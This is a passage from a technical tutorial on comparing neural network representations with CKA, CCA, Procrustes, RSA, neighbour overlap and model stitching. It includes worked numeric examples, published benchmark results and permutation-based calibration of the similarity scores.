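| RSA | 0.73 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 |

The two canonical correlations for P and Q are 1, from the shared dog-face unit, and 0.5, so their mean is 0.75. SVCCA gives the same score because both directions are needed to reach 99% of the variance. PWCCA gives more weight to the first correlation, and its score is 0.85. Rotating P before the comparison lowers PWCCA to 0.81 but does not change the mean canonical correlation.

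Rotating P changes the pictures of its units, as described earlier, but the CKA between the two layers remains exactly 1. By CKA's definition, the layers therefore represent the photographs in the same way, so pictures of units cannot be used in place of CKA.

By contrast, the stretched copy has the same top-activating images as the original, because multiplying a unit's activations by ten does not change which photographs activate it most. Every unit also matches perfectly under one-to-one matching. But CKA falls to 0.71, below its score for P and Q, which differ in what one of their units responds to. The cat's nearest neighbours also change, from the car and the lorry to the dog. Which score is right depends on whether the question is about individual units, the information available to the next layer, or the distances between images.

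### When neighbours and CKA disagree

Rotation affects neither nearest neighbours nor CKA, so we might expect them to agree. Two examples with six images and a single unit per layer show that they can disagree almost completely. With one column each, linear CKA reduces to

(x · y)² / ((x · x)(y · y)),

which is the squared correlation between the two units.

In the first example, the layers have activations (0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21) and (0, 1, 20, 21, 10, 11). The images form three tight pairs in each layer, and two of the pairs swap positions in the second layer. Every image has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. Subtracting the mean of 10.5 from each activation gives vectors x and y with x · y = 201.5 and x · x = y · y = 401.5, so CKA is (201.5 / 401.5)² ≈ 0.25.

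In the second example, the activations are (0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103) and (0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101). Both layers separate the images into the same two distant groups of three, but order them differently within each group. No image has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. For example, the first image is closest to the second in one layer and to the third in the other. Yet x · y is about 15,001 and x · x is about 15,009, so CKA is about 0.999.

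| Score | Three pairs | Two groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| RSA | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Neighbour overlap ignores where the groups lie, whereas linear CKA depends mostly on large differences between images, so a gap of 100 between groups outweighs any change inside them. Counting two neighbours instead of one reverses which example has the higher overlap, because in the second example each image's two nearest neighbours are always the rest of its group.

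The last row uses a different version of CKA, which replaces the product of two rows with exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This value is close to 1 for nearby images and close to 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets how close two images must be to count as nearby. With σ = 1, only the closest images count, and the score is higher for the three pairs than for the two groups, as is the nearest-neighbour score. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to between 0.2 and 0.8 of the median distance between images and found that this version and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments. In the second example, 0.2 of the median distance would be about 20, which is far too wide to detect changes within a group.

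A person looking at the neighbours might not notice these changes either. Suppose the two groups in the second example are three dogs and three cars. Each layer would retrieve a dog for every dog and a car for every car, but the two layers would never retrieve the same one. The two grids would look similar, in agreement with CKA, even though the layers share no nearest neighbours.

### Layer-by-layer heat maps

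A single score compares one pair of layers. To compare whole networks, researchers compute the score for every pair and show the results as a grid, usually with brighter colours for higher scores. Here are made-up CKA values for two networks with four layers each:

| | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, layer 3 | B, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| A, layer 2 | 0.68 | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
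| A, layer 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 | **0.88** | 0.86 |
| A, layer 4 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.87 | **0.91** |

The highest value in each row is on the diagonal, so each layer of A is most similar to the layer at the same depth in B. The bottom right corner is a bright block, so layers 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart across the networks. If the grid compared a network with itself, the diagonal would always be 1 and therefore uninformative. With a symmetric score such as CKA, the two halves of that grid would also mirror each other.

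Bright blocks can be a sign that a network has too many layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a small image classifier two, four and eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% when the depth doubled, then fell to 93.7% at four times the depth and 91.3% at eight. In the heat map of the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they added little. The team checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This check did not depend on CKA, which makes the interpretation convincing.

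Other patterns come from the network's design. ResNets contain shortcuts that carry activations past a block of layers and add them to the block's output. The layers just after these additions resemble one another more than they resemble the layers inside the blocks, so a ResNet's heat map shows a regular grid of light and dark stripes. A reader who didn't know about the shortcuts might mistake the stripes for something the network had learned.

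The axes can also show time. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer during training with every layer at the end, and saw that the layers nearest the input generally reached their final form first. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared a layer with itself at different points over 4,000 passes through the training data. In their maps, the bottom row compares the untrained layer with all later versions, and a bright block along the diagonal marks a period when the representation changed little.

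Sharon and Dar report that in a vision transformer these blocks line up with phases of training, such as the one in which the network starts to memorise unusual examples. But they placed the boundary for that phase by hand, partly by looking at the CKA maps, so its agreement with the blocks is not independent evidence. The later boundary, where training error falls below 0.001, is a fairer comparison. Their time axis is also logarithmic, which makes early blocks look larger than their share of training.

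### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA became popular partly because of a test proposed in the paper that introduced it as a way to compare networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the highest-scoring layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. They reasoned that such networks should develop similar layers at the same depth.

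The table shows the percentage of correct matches. The convolutional networks classified small images from CIFAR-10, and guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. The transformers translated English into German and had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The last column gives the lowest and highest results from four places within a sublayer where the team recorded activations. Linear regression predicts one layer's activations from weighted sums of the other's, and its score is the share of the variance it reproduces.

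| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

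On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost always right, while the scores based on CCA did about as well as guessing or worse. The mean canonical correlation was right 1.4% of the time, which suggests that it consistently gave the wrong layers higher scores. Using thresholds other than 99% didn't make SVCCA reliable.

The transformer results are much less one-sided. Linear CKA beat all the CCA-based scores at only one of the four places, and PWCCA did better than linear CKA at the other three. The transformers' layers, unlike those of the convolutional networks, all have the same width, which may explain part of the difference. Kornblith and colleagues also note that CCA-based scores are sensitive to the number of examples, and the transformer test used 75,804 words and word fragments.

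The test was good evidence in 2019 that CKA could find corresponding layers in convolutional networks where the scores based on CCA could not, but it did not show that CKA was better in general. The test also checks only the order of the scores. A score that gave every corresponding pair 0.31 and every other pair 0.30 would get 100%, so a researcher can't use the 99.3% to judge how alike two layers with a CKA of 0.8 are.

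## Whether the scores are a sound standard

Suppose the top-activating images of two layers look much the same, but the CKA between the layers is only 0.4. A researcher who concludes that the images are misleading is assuming, usually without saying so, that CKA correctly measures whether the two layers represent images in the same way. Without that assumption, the disagreement is as much evidence against CKA as against the images.

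The premise can't hold for every score, because the scores disagree with one another. The stretched copy of layer P, for example, matched the original perfectly by canonical correlation but not by CKA, so the same pictures would be right by one score and wrong by the other. A score's definition shows which differences it ignores, but not whether the remaining differences matter. To find that out, researchers have tested the scores against facts about networks that can be established independently.

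### Sensitivity and specificity

In 2021 Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two criteria from the evaluation of statistical tests. A good score should be sensitive to changes that alter a network's behaviour and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. They first checked each property informally on BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

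One test of specificity compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks make very similar predictions on ordinary data, so their corresponding layers should be close. But according to PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, as it put the second network's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the first network. The Procrustes distance put corresponding layers closer than different layers of the same network only when those different layers were at least four or five apart.

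To check sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those that had the least variation. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. A score counted as detecting the damage once its distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded its usual distance between networks with different starting weights. Before any deletion, the probe's accuracy on BERT's last layer was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

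| Score | Share of components deleted before the score detects it | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points above chance.

Ding and colleagues explain the difference with two layers that vary along the same directions but by different amounts. Suppose the activations have spreads of 10 and 3 along two directions in the first layer, and 10 and 1 in the second. The canonical correlations are all 1, because CCA ignores stretching. CKA is (10²·10² + 3²·1²) / √((10⁴ + 3⁴)(10⁴ + 1⁴)), or about 0.997, because the fourth powers make the weaker direction almost irrelevant. The Procrustes distance does register the change, with a value of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

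Unlike CKA, a unit's top-activating images don't depend on how much its activation varies. If a weakly varying unit in one layer responds to dogs and its counterpart in another layer responds to printed text, their pictures will correctly show the difference while CKA stays close to 1.

### A procedure for testing a score

The two checks rely on intuitions about which networks ought to be alike. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that measures behaviour directly:

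1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some way, such as depth or starting weights.
2. Measure a behaviour f for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
3. For every other representation B, compute the difference in behaviour, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance between A and B according to the score.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the differences and the distances.

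For example, suppose the reference network has an accuracy of 90% and four others have 88%, 84%, 75% and 60%. The differences are 2, 6, 15 and 30 points. If a score gives distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, it puts only the middle two in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8. The reference has to be accurate because two inaccurate networks with the same accuracy may make quite different mistakes, so they can be far apart.

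The table gives the rank correlations for language models. HANS and the stress tests contain sentences unlike those the models had trained on.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and starting weights | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Depth and starting weights | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and starting weights | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
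| Random seed for fine-tuning | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds for all training | Accuracy on antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds for all training | Accuracy on number stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes ranked first in one of the six rows and second in the other five. Its average, 0.58, is only slightly above CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54, so its advantage is consistency. On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA scored nearly the same. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for these models because the layers had more units than there were images.

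The HANS result complicates the original idea of specificity, because part of what had looked like oversensitivity to random seeds reflected real differences in behaviour. The 100 models in that row did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores reflected some of this difference, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences.

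All three scores did badly on the stress tests, and also when ResNets trained from different starting weights classified corrupted images (0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA). Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these sets, which would make any relation harder to detect. Whatever the cause, a score may be of little use for comparing networks that differ only slightly, even if it does well when they differ greatly.

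### Twenty-four measures and six tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures and to networks for images, language and graphs. Two of its six tests compare the scores with differences in networks' predictions. The other four use either networks trained in ways that should make them differ or layers at different depths. In the shortcut test, for instance, the researchers planted a clue to the correct label in the training images and varied how reliable it was.

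The table gives results for ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other rows show how well a score separates the groups of networks, where 1 means perfect separation. Jaccard similarity is closely related to the neighbour overlap described earlier.

| What the score should reflect | One-to-one matching | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA | RSA | Jaccard |
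|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share of random training labels | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reliability of the planted clue | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount of image alteration in training | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
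| Distance between layers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

Results from one network are a poor guide to which score to use on another. CKA looks like the best choice here, but across all the image networks and datasets it ranked eighth, and Jaccard similarity ranked first. CKA ranked first for language and eleventh for graphs.

No measure followed differences in accuracy well. CKA scored highest of the 24 measures on this network, at 0.36, but the statistical significance of that result is doubtful because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

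Small choices in the calculation also matter. Two versions of the Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale both layers to the same overall size. In the test with random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 on BERT and the version without scored 0.86. A report that gives only the name of a score may not show which version was used.

Klabunde and colleagues used only each network's final hidden layer, except in the test of distance between layers. Researchers often use pictures to study middle layers, where the rankings could differ. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned, so a test may sometimes penalise a similarity score for detecting a real difference that the test's design did not anticipate.

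### Agreement with behaviour

Accuracy is a crude summary of behaviour, since two networks can both be right 80% of the time while failing on different images. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 vision models. They then measured how far the models agreed in their probabilities, their confusions between classes, and which images they got right. They repeated this on 20 datasets and correlated these behavioural similarities with the models' representational similarities.

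The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.22 for CCA. It was 0.30 for linear predictivity, a variant of the linear regression score in the 2019 layer-matching test. Bo and colleagues suggest that linear predictivity is too flexible, and report that it can give high scores when trained networks are used to predict the activations of untrained ones.

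These figures are probably the best evidence for using Procrustes or CKA to draw conclusions about behaviour in vision models, but they have two weaknesses. The classifiers used the same activations that the scores compared, so the scores and the measured behaviour were not entirely independent. The set also included untrained networks, which behave very differently from trained ones. The three scores that agreed best with behaviour were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks, so that difference may account for much of the agreement. A correlation among the trained networks alone would be a stricter test.

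Bo and colleagues also point out that networks can produce similar outputs by different internal means. A similarity score or a feature visualisation may therefore describe the representations accurately even when it does not match the networks' behaviour.

### Separating families of models

Another test of a score is whether it rates models from the same family as more alike than models from different families. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between them, divided by the typical spread of the values. In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) computed d′ for 35 models trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by type of architecture and by whether training used labels. Soft matching, in the table below, is like one-to-one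 matching but lets a unit divide its match among several partners.

| Score | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

The averages hide large differences between pairs of families. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a closely related study by the same group, reports RSA's results for each pair. RSA's d′ was 9.94 for convolutional networks trained without labels against ConvNeXt, but 0.79 for the same networks against transformers trained without labels.

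A high d′ is not obviously desirable. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained networks but barely separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of at most 0.61. A score that separates architectures sharply may therefore reflect differences that have little effect on behaviour, which would count as poor specificity in the 2021 framework. But those differences could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether two networks have the same units.

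Wu and colleagues also merged the seven scores into one network of similarities and obtained a d′ of 11.84. Some of the increase in d′ probably comes from the merging method, which repeatedly strengthens links between each model and its nearest neighbours and so tends to make any groups more distinct. In a separate check on brain recordings, the merged network recovered the known relations between visual areas better than any single score.

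No score is best in every test. PWCCA was the most sensitive to deleted components but among the worst at separating families. CKA does well in most of the comparisons on images but is insensitive to weak directions. Procrustes performs reasonably well in many of these tests, but it is rarely the best and does badly in a layer-matching test described below.

### Different features, similar scores

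A high score can mislead even when it accurately reflects the distances between images. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that responds only to how surfaces reflect light and another that responds only to shape. If objects with similar surfaces also tend to have similar shapes, the distances between objects will be much the same in both systems, so the score will be high.

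Here are made-up ratings for gloss and roundness, with four objects in each set:

| Set 1 | Gloss | Roundness | Set 2 | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 8 | Balloon | 9 | 8 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 9 | Shiny tile | 8 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | Tennis ball | 1 | 9 |
| Sofa | 2 | 1 | Brick | 2 | 2 |

Suppose one system has a single unit whose value is gloss, and the other has a single unit whose value is roundness. The RSA score, computed as the ordinary correlation between the six distances in each system, is 0.92 on set 1 and −0.48 on set 2, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of images a "modulation effect".

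Both effects occurred in trained networks. One VGG-16 classifier learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Another learned from the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added to each, in a position that revealed its class. The positions were chosen so that classes far apart in the normal network also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network classified photographs with the pixel perfectly, but did little better than guessing without it. On photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was nearly as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixels' positions did not mirror the normal network's distances.

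In a similar experiment, networks that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that the hierarchy of natural categories could produce the same effect in real datasets, even though nobody arranges them this way. Dogs and cats are closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to aeroplanes, so networks that respond to different properties may still arrange the categories similarly. This seems plausible for broad categories, though it is harder to say how often this hierarchy accounts for most of a score.

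Changing the images solved the problem in this case. All the networks that relied on the pixel had low RSA scores with the normal network on photographs without it. The shortcut test in *ReSi* similarly used test images with clues planted at random, so the clues no longer matched the labels. That may be partly why the scores separated the ResNet-18 networks so well.

Top-activating images could fail in the same way as RSA here. If every dog in the pool had the pixel for "dog", a unit that responds to that pixel would have dogs as its top-activating images, and a viewer would probably notice the dogs rather than the pixel. So if the pictures and the score both depend on the same confounded images, their agreement is weak confirmation. An optimised image might reveal the pixel, and top-activating images would reveal it if they came from a pool with the pixels in random places.

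### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher keeps network A up to a chosen layer and network B from a chosen layer onwards. A simple map, usually a weighted sum plus a constant for each unit, converts A's activations into inputs for B. The similarity score is the accuracy of the combined network divided by the accuracy of B.

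There are two ways to find the map. Direct matching fits the map so that the converted activations are as close as possible to B's own activations for the same images. Task-loss matching keeps both halves of the combined network fixed and trains only the map, so that the network gives the right answers.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together convolutional networks that differed in their starting weights. With task-loss matching, most joins in ResNet-20 kept nearly all of the original accuracy, and the worst, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80%. Direct matching did noticeably worse and failed on several layers.

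They also showed that CKA and stitching can disagree. They stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. Conversely, rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at 1 but usually makes them useless to the layers that follow. CKA alone therefore can't establish whether one layer could replace another.

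Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that stitching with task-loss matching fails a very basic check, although stitching might seem a better standard because it measures something a network can do. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then measured how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, or to the corresponding layer in another network.

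| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet-18 | Corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
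| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

In the transformers, task-loss matching gave some other layer the highest similarity score about three-quarters of the time. It also gave high scores to pairs of layers at opposite ends of a ResNet, even though those layers have different functions.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its usual activations from those produced by unrelated images. They conclude that task-loss matching tends to create activations that are unlike any the second half normally receives but still produce the right answer. Feature visualisation has a similar problem with unnatural images.

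High accuracy after task-loss matching shows that the first half has preserved the information needed for the task, in a form that a simple map can extract, but it doesn't show that the two layers represent images alike. Low accuracy doesn't prove that they differ, because the training may have missed a better map. Direct matching is a stricter test of similarity, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend it as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behaviour.

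### When a picture and a score disagree

When a picture and a score disagree about two representations, the disagreement can't show which one is wrong. Sometimes neither is, because the picture shows a single unit and the score compares whole layers. The table lists some common cases and a way to investigate each.

| Pictures | Score | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units look the same | CKA is low | The units respond to the same things but vary by different amounts | Scale every unit to the same variance and recompute CKA |
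| Units look the same | Correlation between the units is low | The pictures show only the highest activations | Compare images from the middle of the range |
| Units look different | CKA is high | One layer is a rotation of the other, or the difference is in weak directions | Compute the Procrustes distance, which ignores rotation but not weak directions |
| Units seem to respond to different features | RSA or CKA is high | The features occur together in these images | Use images in which the features occur separately |

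Reporting several scores helps because each one ignores different changes. For example, if one-to-one matching is low but CKA and Procrustes both indicate a close match, a rotation is a likely explanation. A single low score would have many more possible explanations.

Reporting several similarity scores makes it harder to pick the one that happens to agree with the pictures. Wu and colleagues warn that relying on one metric invites this kind of cherry-picking. Reporting several scores prevents it only if the researcher chooses them beforehand and publishes all the results.

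The scores should also differ in what they measure. RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent after suitable centring, so agreement between them adds little evidence. A reasonable set for comparing two layers would include one-to-one matching for the units, CKA and Procrustes for the overall arrangement of images, and neighbour overlap for local structure. Direct matching would also help if the claim is that one layer could replace the other. Each value needs a baseline, because some scores rise with network width or depth even when the layers have little in common.

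## Statistical tests of whether visual similarity follows measured similarity

A CKA of 0.6 between two layers may be strong evidence that they are alike or no evidence at all, depending on the CKA two unrelated layers would have on the same images. A correlation of 0.6 between people's ratings of pictures and the CKA scores needs a different baseline. Researchers can obtain both baselines by shuffling, and what they shuffle determines which null hypothesis, or claim of no relation, they are testing.

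| Null hypothesis | What to shuffle | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two representations are unrelated | Which image goes with which row of one matrix | The two representations have something in common |
| Visual similarity carries no information about measured similarity | The labels of the layers (or units) in one of the two sets of similarities | Pairs that look more alike tend to have higher scores |

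Evidence against the first null hypothesis is not evidence against the second. For example, all 45 pairs of ten layers could have a CKA well above chance even if the pairs with the most similar pictures have no higher CKA than the rest. A researcher who finds a significant CKA between two layers and then shows two similar-looking sets of pictures has tested only the first null hypothesis.

### Shuffling the images

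If two representations are unrelated, it shouldn't matter which row of one goes with which row of the other. Gröger and colleagues turn this idea into a calibration that works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s with the rows of the two matrices correctly matched.
2. Put the rows of the second matrix in a random order, so that the dog's row in one layer may sit opposite the lorry's row in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
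3. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. At a significance level of 5%, the critical value τ is the score at position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up.
5. Rescale the score to max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0), if its highest possible value is 1.

If K = 199 and three of the shuffled scores are at least as high as s, then p = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The added ones count the correct order along with the 199 shuffles, because it is no more likely than they are to give a high score if the representations are unrelated. Without the added ones, p could be exactly zero, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify. The critical value τ is the 190th of the 200 scores in ascending order. Rescaling turns every score up to τ into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1.

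Gröger and colleagues found that the critical value settles after about 50 shuffles, and recommend at least 200. The test also assumes the images are interchangeable. If they include many frames from each of a few videos, for example, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves those groups.

### Why chance scores rise with width

The sum in linear CKA's numerator, Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ), includes the terms with i = j, which compare each image with itself. Those terms are always positive, so they raise the sum even when the two layers' representations are unrelated.

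For two unrelated layers with d independent units each, all with a variance of 1, xᵢ · xᵢ is about d. The n self-comparisons therefore contribute about nd², while the terms for different images are positive about as often as negative and roughly cancel. The denominator is about nd² + n²d, because it squares the products for different images and they no longer cancel. Dividing one by the other gives a chance level of roughly d / (n + d):

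| Units per layer | Chance CKA, 1,000 images | Chance CKA, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The units in a trained layer are correlated, so the layer behaves like one with fewer independent units and its chance level is lower than in the table. Calibration can still reverse the ranking of two comparisons. With 1,000 images, a CKA of 0.60 between layers of 1,000 independent units becomes (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, while a CKA of 0.40 between layers of 100 independent units becomes (0.40 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.34.

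Width also inflates CKA between layers that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple model of two such layers, that CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of images stays fixed, however weak the real similarity. In very wide layers of this kind, every image is almost perpendicular to every other, so the two layers' tables of relations between images look the same. In a check on pretrained vision transformers with 1,024 images, the critical value rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

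Not every score behaves like this. RSA's chance level stays near zero at any width, and width doesn't affect that of neighbour overlap either.

### Why a maximum rises with depth

Researchers comparing whole networks often don't know which layers should match, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two ten-layer networks have 100 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of passing a threshold by luck, at least one would pass it 99.4% of the time.

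The expected maximum rises slowly with the number of scores. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 (every pairing of layers between two 100-layer networks) is about 3.9 above. Real networks give fewer independent scores because neighbouring layers resemble each other. If chance scores vary little, even 3.9 standard deviations may be a small difference in score.

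To calibrate a maximum, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images, use the same new order for every layer of the second network, recompute the whole grid of scores and record the highest. They repeat this K times and use the recorded maxima to compute p, the critical value and the rescaled score as before. Using one order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. In simulations with unrelated networks, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth.

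### What remains after calibration

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues tested this on the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision transformers. The models processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, and the score for each pair was the maximum over all pairs of layers. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model.

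| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA, which corrects for the comparisons of images with themselves, still correlated with capability before calibration. Width therefore probably wasn't the only cause of the original trend, and the choice of the best layers may explain some of the rest. Gröger and colleagues write that the convergence in global measures "largely disappears". That describes unbiased CKA well, but linear CKA still has a moderate correlation of 0.45.

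All 204 pairs were significant for both linear CKA and neighbour overlap, most with p ≈ 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles, so the p-values did not distinguish the two kinds of score. The models' representations were clearly related, but only the size of the calibrated score showed whether the relation strengthened with capability.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which images are neighbours, but not on global structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore add a global score that ignores distances. For each representation, they find the minimum spanning tree, the n − 1 links that connect all n images with the smallest total length,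 and calculate the share of links that two trees have in common.

After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97. You and colleagues interpret this as convergence in global structure, but the two scores overlap considerably by construction. A minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour. Two images can be each other's nearest neighbours and share a link, so a tree of n images has at least n/2 of these links, which is more than half of its total. They acknowledge that individual links may be short, and say that "global" refers to the connected whole.

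Their results on distances are more convincing. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|difference in log distance| / t), so a smaller t penalises differences in length more heavily. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. Average neighbour overlap necessarily falls as t shrinks, so they also tested whether the relation between overlap and model size weakened. For language models, the average rank correlation between the two fell from 0.74 at t = 1 to 0.29 at t = 0.0001.

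You and colleagues tested that fall by shuffling model sizes rather than images. Each language model appears in 17 of the 204 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. They reassigned sizes within each of three families, which contain five, three and four language models, and applied each assignment to all the vision models at once. The fall was at least as large in 1.56% of the 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 possible assignments. A test comparing feature visualisations with similarity scores needs the same kind of shuffling.

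### A study of ten layers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layers with similar pictures also have a high CKA. The study could run as follows:

1. Choose ten layers, and from each layer the same number of units at random. Make every unit's pictures with the same method and settings.
2. Show raters two sheets of pictures at a time, one sheet per layer, and ask how alike they look on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters shouldn't know which layers they are looking at or what the scores are. Randomise the order of the pairs and which sheet is on the left.
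3. Subtract each rater's average, since some people give higher ratings than others, and average the results for each pair. This gives a 10 × 10 matrix of visual similarities.
4. Compute CKA for the same pairs, preferably on photographs outside the pool that supplied the pictures. This gives a second 10 × 10 matrix.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 45 entries above the diagonal of one matrix and the corresponding entries of the other.
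6. Shuffle the layers' labels in the visual matrix, recompute the correlation, and repeat this 9,999 times. Compute p with the same add-one formula as before.

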